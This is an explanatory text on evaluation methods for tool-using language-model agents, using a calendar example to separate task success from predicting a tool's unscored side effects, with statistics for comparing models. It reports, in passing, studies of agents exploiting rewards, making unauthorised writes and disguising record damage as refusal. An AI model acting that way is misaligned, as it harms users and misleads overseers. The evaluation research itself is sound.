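# Testing whether agents trained on tool feedback understand what their tools do, apart from how often they succeed

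## Why a task score does not show what an agent knows about its tools

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software it can operate. A person gives it a task in ordinary words. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A program runs the tool and returns text or data, called the observation, which the model reads before writing its next call. Such tools can search the web, query databases, edit files or send messages.

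Developers now train models specifically to use tools, and they judge the result mostly by task success, the share of tasks whose final outcome passes a check. Agents usually complete more tasks after this training, but they may not have learned what their tool calls do. This matters in practice because calls often change things that the check doesn't cover.

### The agent loop and two ways of training it

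*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the loop between an agent and its environment. In each round, the agent has a description of the environment, the task, the observations so far, and an interface specification that gives each tool's name, function description and call format. From these it writes a call as text. If the call is valid, the environment executes it and returns the next observation. The run ends when the agent solves the task or reaches a step limit. In most environments the outcome is 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average outcome over the tasks.

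The environment state is everything the tools can read or change, such as database records, outgoing mail and bookings. An observation may reveal very little of it.

Execution feedback means the observations and rewards that come from running tools, as opposed to text about them, such as a manual. In trajectory fine-tuning, developers record a stronger "teacher" model's tool calls and the resulting observations as it works through tasks, then train the target model to imitate the recording. In outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the target model uses the tools itself and receives a reward that depends on whether it completed the task.

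In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) mainly use an outcome reward to train an agent that handles customer requests in a simulated shop. The main reward is 1 if the final database contains the required changes and the agent's reply gives the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise. Some smaller terms, including a check on intermediate calls, discourage the model from exploiting the reward. The model attempts each task several times, and the update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely relative to the others. With tasks aimed at the agent's own earlier failures, single-attempt success for a small Qwen model rose from 66.4 to 74.9 per cent. The model got better at changing customers' orders correctly, but the main reward does not measure whether it could have described, before making a call, what the call would do.

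The policy, π(a | h), gives the next call a from the history h, which includes the task. The transition function, P(o, s′ | h, a), gives the observation o and the new state s′ from the history and the call. Both kinds of training adjust the policy. The model may also come to represent the transition function, since knowing what calls do is one good basis for choosing among them, but neither objective requires it. The policy can even improve while prediction gets worse. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mismatched observations. These agents completed more tasks than the base model but predicted results less accurately.

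### A calendar tool

Suppose an office calendar offers a tool called `move_event`, which takes an event's identifier and a new time. Each call changes the event's time, emails all the attendees, and releases the meeting room booked for the old slot. The tool returns the observation "Event updated". In a benchmark task, the agent must move Thursday's budget review to 3 pm, and the check compares the event's time in the calendar with 3 pm.

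The change of time is a scored effect because the check covers it, while the emails and the lost room are unscored effects. An agent that makes the call passes even if forty people have received an unwanted email and the meeting no longer has a room.

Effect understanding is the ability to predict, explain and anticipate what a tool call changes, including changes that the task score doesn't measure. To predict, the agent must state the result of a call before the call runs, such as the new time, the emails and the freed room. To explain, it must give the reason for a result. If the room turns out to be gone, the agent should trace this to its own earlier `move_event` call and be able to say what would have happened if the event had never had a room. To anticipate, it must act on a consequence without being prompted, for instance by looking for a free room at 3 pm before moving the event,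 or by asking the user whether the attendees should hear about the change yet. An agent can have one of these abilities without another. For example, it might correctly answer a direct question about the room but not check for one in the middle of a task.

### How an agent passes without understanding

The simplest way for an agent to pass a task without understanding its tools is to repeat a sequence of steps from training. If every rescheduling task in the training data follows the sequence "find the event, move it, report back", an agent that reproduces those steps will pass even if it doesn't know what moving the event does to the room. Familiar tool names also help, because an agent can make a good guess at the scored effect from the words "move event", though not at the other two effects.

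Gu and colleagues call reliance on such regularities an interface shortcut. They contrast it with semantic learning, where the agent chooses tools by their described function and by what the observations confirm. Developers often collect training trajectories and run the benchmark in the same environment, with the same names and formats. Gu and colleagues' central point is that the shortcut and semantic learning can then produce identical scores, so evaluators may not be able to tell which one an agent is using. Renaming the actions can distinguish the two, and several fine-tuned agents lost much of their score when this was done.

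An agent can also succeed by going round the tool altogether. In the calendar it might delete the budget review and create a new event at 3 pm. The check passes, and the run contains no evidence at all about `move_event`. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, have an exact way of separating out this kind of success. They study whether agents discover a useful tool that nobody has told them to build, and they record whether the agent held the ingredients for the tool, whether it built the tool, and whether it solved the task ("win"). From these come five quantities:

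- C = Pr(hold), which they call curiosity
- R = Pr(build | hold), recognition
- E = Pr(win | build), efficiency
- G = Pr(win and no build), success without the tool
- S = Pr(win), the ordinary success rate

Every win happens either with the tool or without it, so S = Pr(win and build) + G. Nobody can build the tool without holding its ingredients, so Pr(build) = C × R, and multiplying by E gives the first term. Hence

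S = CRE + G.

This formula assumes nothing about independence or how the agent works, and it applies to any tool that has a prerequisite. For the calendar, let "hold" mean that the agent has found the event's identifier, "build" that it calls `move_event`, and "win" that the time ends up right. Suppose two agents both find the identifier every time and both score 0.80. The first calls `move_event` in every run and gets the time right in 80 per cent of them, so its score is 1 × 1 × 0.8 + 0. The second calls the tool in only 10 per cent of its runs, always with success, and in another 70 per cent it gets the time right by deleting and recreating the event, so its score is 1 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.7. Most of the second agent's successes therefore don't involve the tool under study.

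Something close to this happened in one of their experiments, on long division. The agent had between 4 and 20 tools with random single-letter names and uninformative descriptions, and one of them would return the answer. From the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 27-billion-parameter one, overall success rose from 0.46 to 0.88, while the rate of finding the right tool fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The largest model averaged 0.2 tool calls per episode and solved 157 of 180 problems by working them out itself. C and E were close to 1 by design, because the tools were available from the start and calling the right one counted as success. The identity therefore reduces to roughly S = R + G, and nearly all of the largest model's success was G.

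The comparison is between models of different sizes, so it does not measure what training does to one model. A low R does not prove inability either, because R records what the agent chose to do. When the prompt stated that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the 27-billion-parameter model found that tool in 60 per cent of episodes. Even the CRE term counts only scored effects, so an agent could have C, R and E all equal to 1 on the calendar benchmark without knowing that the tool sends email.

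### Watching the calls instead of the outcome

The last way an agent can succeed without knowing how a tool works is by retrying. It may call `move_event` with the event's title instead of the identifier the tool requires, read the error message, look up the identifier and try again. The final check covers only the corrected time, so an obvious remedy is to examine the steps of the run as well as its result.

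*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such repairs are. A prefix is the first k calls of a run. It is executable if every call in it names an available tool, fits that tool's declared format, meets the tool's preconditions in the current state, and refers only to values that exist at that point. First-error depth is the position of the first call that breaks any of these conditions. The trajectory executability rate, q, is the share of runs with no such call, and the recovery rate, r, is the share of the remaining runs that succeed anyway. If s is the success rate among runs with no such call, overall success is qs + (1 − q)r.

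In one of their conditions, Llama-4 Maverick worked on a multi-turn function-calling benchmark using a plan that nothing had checked in advance. It succeeded in 148 of 200 runs, a rate of 0.74, but 138 of those successes (93 per cent) came after at least one invalid call. The other 10 were the only runs that were executable throughout. A version that checked its plan before acting raised the executability rate from 0.05 to 0.88, but the success rate rose only from 0.74 to 0.79.

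Executability describes an agent's conduct much better than the success rate does, and it may be the more important number for anyone paying for failed transactions, but it does not measure whether the agent understands what its calls do. A call to `move_event` with a valid identifier and a free slot is executable, and it clears the event's room and sends the emails whether or not the agent expected this. An agent that knows the tool well may also try to move an event that might be locked, because trying is the easiest way to find out. Rezaeian and colleagues warn that executability does not certify semantic correctness. Counts of steps or repeated calls have the same limitation, since they describe which calls the agent made and how the environment responded, and agents with different knowledge of the tool can produce the same record.

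### How an agent fails in spite of understanding

A low score is also poor evidence that an agent doesn't understand its tools. An agent may know what `move_event` does but keep writing the time in a format the tool rejects until it runs out of steps. Or it may be able to predict the result of each move separately but plan badly, moving six meetings in an order that leaves two in conflict.

Agents show related planning failures when the predictions come from an external source. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could consult a world model, a tool that predicts what an action will lead to. The agents generally did worse when they were forced to use it than when it was optional. Agents can evidently have access to a forecast without using it well, although an external simulator is only an imperfect substitute for knowledge the agent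 holds itself.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models expressed in text, describes a benchmark called Task2Quiz that measures an agent's task success rate and separately scores its understanding of the environment, using questions about the world it has just acted in. Task success falls sharply as tasks get harder, while the understanding score stays comparatively stable. According to the survey, this shows that agents may complete tasks without truly understanding the world. The pattern fits the opposite interpretation at least as well, that agents still understand the environment but can no longer use that understanding to complete tasks, and under either interpretation neither score can substitute for the other.

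### The argument that capable agents must have a model of the world

A serious theoretical argument against this view comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025). In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent that is good enough at a broad enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. If they are right and the result applies to tool-using agents, a high score would be evidence of understanding.

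Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a condition on the course of events, such as reaching a given state next, or eventually. Goals combine into sequences, whose length is their depth, and into alternatives joined by "or". The assumption about competence is that for every combined goal up to some depth n greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The theorem is that anyone with access to the policy can then compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

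$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that `move_event` releases the room only some of the time, and an examiner wants to know how often. The examiner sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can start with action a, and succeed if the room is released in at most k of the next n moves, or start with action b, and succeed if the room is released in more than k of them. A competent agent chooses the likelier alternative, so its first action shows which one that is. The examiner repeats this for different values of k. The value at which the agent switches lies near the typical number of releases in n moves, so dividing it by n gives an estimate of the probability without requiring the agent to predict anything in words.

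The bound tightens as depth increases. For a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.5, the permitted error is 0.71 at depth 2, which is no constraint, and 0.07 at depth 101. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, however well the agent performs.

The theorem is relevant to real agents even if they never satisfy its competence condition. The proof needs only n suitably chosen goals, a tiny part of the whole set. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound gave no guarantee, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

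How much a benchmark score shows about an agent's knowledge depends on which goals the agent has mastered. To recover the probability that moving a meeting releases its room, the examiner needs an agent that does well at goals about the room, and the calendar benchmark has none. A perfect score on it shows only that the agent is competent at one kind of shallow goal, which involves one part of the state. A thousand more rescheduling tasks would add no evidence about whether the agent knows what happens to the room.

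Ordinary tool use breaks other assumptions. An agent can't unsend an email, so some states are unreachable once it has acted. Language models usually sample their calls at random, and much of the state is hidden from them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to random policies (for δ below one half) and to partly hidden states. The paper also shows that, for deterministic policies, goals with only two alternatives each are enough. But the extension still defines goals in terms of the true state. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A benchmark sets this kind of goal when it passes a run because the tool returned "Event updated".

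Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that the policy encodes a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An agent's choices could therefore encode how often rooms get released even if the agent gives the wrong answer when asked.

The theorem does support a better benchmark. It could include tasks such as "move the review to 3 pm and keep a room for it" or "move it without contacting the clients", and check the room and the outbox as well as the time. An agent would struggle to succeed consistently across many such combinations without some working model of what `move_event` does, but its success would not show whether it could state or explain what the tool does.

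## Setting up the comparison: which models, which tool calls, which statistic

To learn what training taught an agent about its tools, an evaluator has to ask both the trained agent and other models what the tools do, then compare their answers. A poor choice of models, questions or statistic can make understanding seem to improve when it hasn't, or hide a real improvement, so the evaluator should choose all three before running anything.

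### A claim that could turn out false

The claim "training raised prediction accuracy on unscored effects of unseen calls" is more useful than "training improved the agent's understanding of the calendar", which would fit almost any result. Prediction accuracy is the share of held-out transitions whose result a model describes correctly before seeing it, under scoring rules the evaluator fixes in advance.

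The word "unseen" needs a definition, because it could mean a familiar tool with new arguments in a new state, or a tool that never appeared in training. The evaluator also needs to decide how large a rise must be to matter. If the minimum is 5 percentage points, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise that is wholly below 5 points counts against the claim, one wholly above 5 supports it, and one that includes 5 leaves it undecided.

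*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of agents that damage records while carrying out tasks, shows the value of writing down in advance what result would demote a headline claim. Its initial headline was that agents in general disguise damage as refusal. In two models held back to test this, only 1 of 16 damaging runs did so, and the paper withdrew the general claim.

### The models

The comparison starts from the base model, meaning the model just before the training under evaluation. If a developer fine-tuned a model on recorded trajectories and then applied reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model is the base for any claim about the reinforcement learning.

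The evaluator also needs several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), because knowledge and task score can change at different times. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned small models on tool use and other tasks and tracked their older abilities. On tool use, the models kept some of those abilities while their accuracy on the new task was low, then lost them rapidly as that accuracy neared its peak. Comparing only the first and last models would not have shown when the loss happened.

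The evaluator should choose the checkpoints by training step, before seeing their results. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 75 training runs to measure how much choosing by results overstates the gain. Picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half of the test items gave an apparent gain of 1.33 points on that half and 0.05 points on the other.

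The most informative comparison, and the easiest for evaluations to omit, is with a model that has a similar task score but learned by another method. Comparing a trained agent with its base model is less informative because the two also differ in other ways, such as formatting, persistence and length of reasoning. If two models complete about the same share of tasks and one predicts tool effects much better, the task score can't account for the difference. Che and colleagues trained two such agents in a simulated household. Training on true observations raised task success from 11.5 to 37.3 per cent and prediction accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent. The agent trained on mismatched observations completed almost as many tasks, 34.6 per cent, but its prediction accuracy was only 27.3 per cent. Without this second agent, the first agent's gains would suggest that it acted better because it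 understood more.

Research on forgetting uses the same design. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. They found that, at equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models fine-tuned on their own outputs. Both studies measured general skills, not knowledge of tools, so they are precedents for the method but weak evidence about what results to expect here.

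To find a match, the evaluator can fine-tune the same base model under several settings and keep the version whose task score is within, say, 3 points of the agent's. Because scores are noisy, selecting the match on one half of the held-out tasks and confirming it on the other half is safer. Even a good match doesn't explain why the two models differ. The fine-tuned model may have been trained on a teacher's calls that the agent never tried, and separating such causes requires controls during training, such as deliberately wrong feedback.

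### One pool of calls for every model

Training changes which calls an agent makes, and some calls have far more predictable results than others. If each model is asked about its own calls, a difference in scores may therefore reflect which calls the models made rather than how well they understand the tools.

An experiment designed for another purpose shows this effect. In *OBSSPEC*, Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a small second model to speed up the training of a terminal agent by predicting each command's output while the command was still running. As the agent trained for 500 steps, they froze one copy of the predictor after step 100 and kept updating another on the agent's latest runs. The updated copy was ahead by 4.8 percentage points at step 200 and 9.1 points at step 500.

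| Agent's training step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen predictor, exact matches (%) | 59.1 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Updated predictor, exact matches (%) | 59.1 | 62.6 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 66.5 |

The gap widened both because the updated copy had more training and because that training was more relevant. The frozen copy's figures are cleaner evidence because that predictor did not change after step 100. Its accuracy still fell by almost 5 points and then partly recovered, because the agent was issuing different commands in different situations. The updated copy got worse between steps 200 and 300 despite more training, and a reader who saw only those two figures would conclude that it had forgotten something about terminals.

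A change in the mix of commands is enough to cause swings of this size. At step 500 the updated predictor matched the output of `mkdir`, which creates a directory and normally prints nothing, 97 per cent of the time. It matched `cat`, which prints a file, 80 per cent of the time, `ls`, which lists a directory, 39 per cent, and `date` almost never. If an agent that used `cat` and `ls` equally often switched to using `cat` for four in five of those calls, the overall match rate of a predictor with those rates would rise from about 60 per cent to 72 per cent, with no improvement on either command.

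Training on tool feedback systematically changes an agent's calls, at least by reducing mistakes. In Che and colleagues' household environment, 63 per cent of the base model's steps failed to execute an action, compared with 19 per cent for the model trained on true observations. If each model had answered questions about its own steps, the base model would have been asked mostly about steps that failed and the trained model mostly about steps that succeeded.

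The comparison uses a fixed pool of transitions, so every model receives the same histories and calls and predicts the result of each call. Che and colleagues tested all their models on the same 1,200 transitions in each text environment. In the household environment, half of the transitions came from the benchmark's in-domain test tasks and half from its out-of-domain test tasks.

A pool of calls taken from one model's runs may favour that model. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* by following a known solution through each of 31 text games and recording the result of every valid action at every step, whether or not it belonged to the solution. For each action verb, they sampled up to 10 of the resulting 76,369 transitions that changed the game's state and up to 10 that did not. A script could do the same for the calendar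 by trying each tool at each point of a solved task, and could add some invalid calls, which the text-game method leaves out.

A fixed pool of scripted calls could miss all the calls that only the trained agent makes, and those may be the ones it has learned most about. A reasonable compromise is to draw equal numbers of transitions from the script, the base model, the trained agent and the matched model, test every model on all of them, and report accuracy by source as well as overall. If the trained agent is ahead only on calls from its own runs, it has learned something about what its tools do, but only for the kinds of calls it makes.

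The pool must also exclude the training trajectories and the task templates behind them. "Move the budget review to 3 pm" and "move the staff lunch to noon" are different tasks from one template, so an agent trained on the first has already practised nearly the same task as the second. For their web-browsing experiment, Che and colleagues assigned all tasks from each template to either training or evaluation. They also removed evaluation tasks that place orders or publish posts, because these alter the shared website and can disturb other attempts. That makes sense when measuring task success, but a test of whether agents understand their tools' effects needs calls that change the website. Each of these calls needs to run in its own copy of the environment.

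### Dividing the pool

Overall accuracy on the pool is hard to interpret, so the evaluator labels each transition in four ways and reports the groups separately.

| Division | How to label it | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Scored or unscored effect | Compare what changed with what the success check reads | Taking knowledge of the rewarded effect for knowledge of the tool |
| Seen or unseen tool | Search the training trajectories for the tool | Taking recall for understanding |
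| Successful or failed call | Read the returned status and confirm it against the state | Giving too much credit for predicting error messages |
| Change or no change | Compare the relevant record before and after the call | Rewarding a model that always predicts that nothing happens |

Each effect of a call is labelled "scored" or "unscored" separately, so a single `move_event` call yields questions of both kinds. To find all the effects, the evaluator copies the environment state before and after the call and lists the differences. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, applies this method to whole tasks. It lists every inserted, deleted and updated record and compares the list with the changes the task requires. An agent that makes any other change fails the task, so side effects count as scored in that benchmark. An effect's label therefore depends on the check that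 the agent's developers used in training, and the evaluator has to read that check's code.

In most benchmarks the check is narrower. In one task in *No Task Fails Every Time*, three held-out models produced 20 damaging runs. In 18 of them the agent left the status field alone but changed others, such as the description or the closing notes, and the environment's own check passed all 18. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models and found that 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal also wrote something the user had not authorised. A state comparison will therefore find many unscored effects to ask about, though these runs don't show that the agents failed to foresee them. The comparison will only find effects in the parts of the state it copies, so for the calendar the copy must include the outbox.

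Whether a call changes the state can matter more than all the other labels. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model only as a predictor, and tested it on the text-game transitions from Wang and colleagues. Overall accuracy rose from 32.9 to 57.0 per cent. It rose from 38.9 to 73.6 per cent on transitions where the state stayed the same, but only from 24.2 to 33.1 per cent on those where something changed. These averages imply that unchanged cases made up about 59 per cent of the test set and supplied about 20 of the 24 points of overall gain.

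The last two divisions in the table overlap but are not the same. For example, a successful search changes nothing, and a `move_event` call might time out after emailing the attendees. Questions about unscored effects also need cases where the effect doesn't occur, such as events that never had a room. Otherwise, a model could do well by answering "the room is released" every time.

### Comparing two gains

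Suppose the pool contains 200 questions about scored effects and 200 about unscored effects, and the base model and the trained agent both answer all of them.

| | Base model | Trained agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored effects | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Unscored effects | 40% | 41% | +1 point |

The difference in differences is 20 − 1 = 19 points. Subtracting one gain from the other removes anything that raises both by the same amount, such as a tidier answer format or a better grasp of the instructions. The result suggests that training improved prediction mainly for the effects the check rewards. The agent learned something true about its tools, but there is little sign that it learned about effects the check doesn't cover.

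Something other than the reward could have caused the difference. The unscored questions may be harder, since working out whether a room is free again can take several steps of inference, while the new time appears in the call itself. The training observations may also never have revealed the unscored effects. An agent that only read "Event updated" had no chance to learn about the room, whatever the reward was. The evaluator can check the second possibility by separating the unscored effects that were revealed during training from those that never were.

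The choice of scale also affects which gain looks larger. A rise from 50% to 70% is larger than a rise from 90% to 97% in percentage points but smaller in odds, because the odds of a correct answer grow 2.3-fold in the first case and 3.6-fold in the second. Reporting both scales is worthwhile when the two groups start far apart. It also helps to compare only questions of similar difficulty for the base model, provided the evaluator judges difficulty from a separate set of answers.

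A stronger remedy, though it requires more training, is to train two agents, with the reward check covering the event's time for one and the room for the other. Each effect is then scored for one agent and unscored for the other, so the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out.

### Testing whether a gain is more than noise

Both models answer the same questions, so the evaluator should compare them question by question. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for two models with right-or-wrong answers. The test uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that only the trained agent got right and c the number that only the base model got right. If training made no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability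 of one half. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) sets out for a comparison of Yiddish language models, uses this distribution to compute the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

These counts fit the invented percentages:

| | Both right | Only trained agent right (b) | Only base model right (c) | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored effects | 88 | 52 | 12 | 48 |
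| Unscored effects | 67 | 15 | 13 | 105 |

The 28 disagreements on unscored effects split 15 to 13. Only a 14 to 14 split would be more even, and it has a probability of 0.15, so the two-sided p-value is 0.85. The disagreements on scored effects split 52 to 12, and a split at least that uneven has a probability below one in a million.

A p-value of 0.85 is not evidence that the gain is zero. With n questions, the standard error of the gain is

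$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 2.6 points for the unscored effects. The 95 per cent interval runs from −4.2 to +6.2 points. It includes the 5-point minimum that the evaluator set at the start, so the original claim remains undecided. Nor is it valid to conclude that the two gains differ because one is significant and the other isn't. The difference of 19 points needs an interval of its own, and if the two groups of questions are independent it runs from about 10 to 28 points.

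A published result can depend on very few tasks that only one of the two models solved. In Che and colleagues' web experiment, training raised the number of tasks that the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts from 70 to 80 out of 201 (exact McNemar p = 0.041). These figures are consistent with 15 tasks that only the trained model solved and 5 that only the base model solved. If the second number had been 7, the p-value would have been about 0.13.

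McNemar's test treats the questions as independent, which they aren't if several come from the same task. Five questions about one rescheduling episode share a history, and a model that misreads the history may get all five wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without allowance for such groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct error was three times the naive one. For a comparison of two models, let d be the trained agent's score on a question minus the base model's, and d̄ the average of d over all questions. Miller's formula is then equivalent to

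$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{tasks}}\Big(\sum_{\text{questions}}(d-\bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

Deviations within a task are added together before squaring, so tasks whose questions all deviate in the same direction increase the standard error. The bootstrap is the simplest method for the difference in differences, where one call can supply both a scored and an unscored question. The evaluator draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the 19-point estimate each time, and takes the middle 95 per cent of several thousand results. The evaluator can use one question per task to keep the exact McNemar test. None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs, so a claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, needs several runs.

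### How many questions

The number of questions depends on the smallest gain worth detecting, δ, and on how often the models disagree, D. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{D-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The models in the example disagreed on 28 of 200 unscored questions, so D is 0.14. To detect a gain of 5 points the evaluator needs about 430 questions, and to detect 3 points about 1,200. Grouping by task raises these numbers. With five questions per task and a correlation of 0.25 between paired differences within a task, the variance doubles, since 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the 430 questions become about 860, from some 170 tasks.

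More samples per question can partly substitute for more questions when a model's answers vary between attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature for the same purpose, because this can bias the scores or turn variation within questions into variation between them, which extra samples don't reduce. Che and colleagues generated their predictions without random sampling. This makes the predictions repeatable, but it tests the model in a different setting from the one it acts in.

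Five models make ten pairs, and the four divisions make sixteen groups, so some comparisons will look significant by chance. The evaluator should name one primary comparison, here the base model against the final checkpoint on unscored effects of unseen calls, and correct the others for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's method. This method ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) instead fits all the models in one regression that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and shows that with two models it gives the same answer as Miller's paired method. Few evaluators can include 860 questions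 in each of the sixteen groups, so the group used for the primary comparison should get its full number first.

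## Asking the agent to predict the result of a tool call

With the models chosen and the pool of transitions ready, the most direct test is to show a model a call that hasn't run yet and ask what it will do. The evaluator works through five steps:

1. Freeze a transition at the point where the call exists but hasn't run.
2. Show the model the history up to that point, and the call.
3. Withhold the result, along with anything later in the run that would reveal it.
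4. Ask for the result in a fixed form of words, with no tools available.
5. Score the answer against what happened when the call ran in its own copy of the environment.

In the calendar, the history might show that the agent looked up Thursday's budget review and found 40 attendees and a booking for Room 4 at 2 pm. The call is `move_event`, with the review's identifier and a new time of 3 pm. The evaluator could ask an open question ("What will this call change?") or a specific one ("Will Room 4 be free at 2 pm?"). The specific question is easier because it reveals that the room matters, so the two kinds need separate scores.

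The history must contain enough information to predict the result. If it never mentions a room, nobody could predict that Room 4 becomes free, and a wrong answer would not be evidence of how well the model understands the tool. *MemWM* (2026), a study of language models trained to predict results in three text environments, found that a small predictor scored 0.85 out of 1 on simulated science tasks with only the current observation and 0.91 with ten steps of history.

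If the tool's description states that the tool emails all attendees, a model can answer correctly just by reading it. Every model should therefore see the same description, and a second version of the question can leave out the sentence about emails to test whether the model knows this without being told.

### What the answer should contain

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the result of a call.

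| Target | Correct answer for the calendar | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | "Event updated" | The environment supplies the correct answer | It may omit most effects, or contain text that nobody could predict |
| List of state changes | Review at 3 pm, 40 emails sent, Room 4 free at 2 pm | It covers unscored effects | The evaluator needs copies of the state before and after the call |
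| Success or error | Success | Scoring is trivial | Always guessing the commoner outcome can score well |
| Resource use | 2 seconds, and 40 messages from the daily email allowance | Tool names give little away | Timings vary between machines |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used the full observation as the target in five text environments. The model had to produce the next observation and say whether the task was now complete, and an answer counted only if it matched the truth exactly. They tested seven general-purpose models of the time, with and without three worked examples in the prompt, and two small models that they had trained as predictors. These are some of the results, as percentages of exact matches:

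| | Household | Science | Text game | Online shop | Web services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a predictor | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

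The web services are the closest of the five to ordinary tool use, and all seven general models scored zero on them in both conditions. This is weak evidence that the models don't understand what the services do, because a response can include names, numbers and formatting that no one could work out from the call, and a single different character makes the whole answer wrong. The trained predictor, which had seen many such responses (the training set held 160,000 samples), matched nearly half of the test responses exactly, so much of the difficulty was probably in knowing the conventions of the text.

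The full observation can also be too easy to predict. `move_event` returns "Event updated" whenever it works, so a model could predict the observation for every successful call without knowing about the emails or the room. To test whether a model understands a tool's effects, it is usually best to have it predict the list of state changes. Having it predict success or error as well takes little extra work.

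Resource use is a less obvious prediction target, but it often matters to whoever pays for the calls. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) include it in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*. They took 435 cases from a benchmark of real bug fixes in Python libraries and ran the relevant tests before and after each fix. They recorded whether the test passed, the class of any exception, the peak memory, the running time, and the functions and lines that used the most memory or time. They then gave twelve models the test and the library code it runs, and asked them to predict all of these in one structured answer. The main results score every prediction except the exception class.

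Bogomolov and Zharov compared the base-10 logarithms of the predicted and true values, because running times and memory use range from tiny to very large. GPT-5.4 had the smallest average errors, 0.57 for memory and 0.58 for time, so its typical guess was off by a factor of nearly four. Models did worse at finding the slowest function. Even the best model included it among its first five guesses in only 17 per cent of cases, and many of the functions that models named had never run.

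### Free text, fixed options or probabilities

A free-text answer is the most demanding format and the hardest to score, because the model must think of the effect itself. A fixed template with one line each for records changed, messages sent and resources freed is a reasonable compromise, though the headings give the model hints about which effects to consider.

Multiple choice removes most of the scoring problem, but a model may recognise "Room 4 becomes free" as plausible when it would never have mentioned the room itself, or rule out the wrong options because they are badly written. To prevent this, the evaluator can take the wrong options from the real results of other calls in the same state, so that each option is correct for some item in the test, and shuffle their order. Running the test once with the call hidden is also worthwhile, because a score far above chance would show that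 the options reveal the answer.

The third format doesn't require the model to write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the evaluator can check whether the true result gets a higher probability than a mismatched one. Since these probabilities are tiny, it is normal to work with their logarithms. A direct comparison can mislead, because some sentences are more probable than others whatever the call. Comparing the same two sentences after two different calls solves this. Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities:

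| | "Room 4 is free at 2 pm" | "Room 4 is booked at 2 pm" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After `move_event` | −9 | −7 | −2 |
| After a call that only reads the event | −14 | −6 | −8 |

The model assigns "booked" a higher probability in both rows, so it would be wrong on `move_event` if scored by a direct comparison. But `move_event` raises the log-odds of "free" by 6 compared with the reading call, as it should. Any general preference for one wording, or for shorter sentences, appears in both rows and cancels out. The test is lenient because the model gets credit for a shift in the right direction even if it would still give the wrong answer when asked. The test also requires the model's token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

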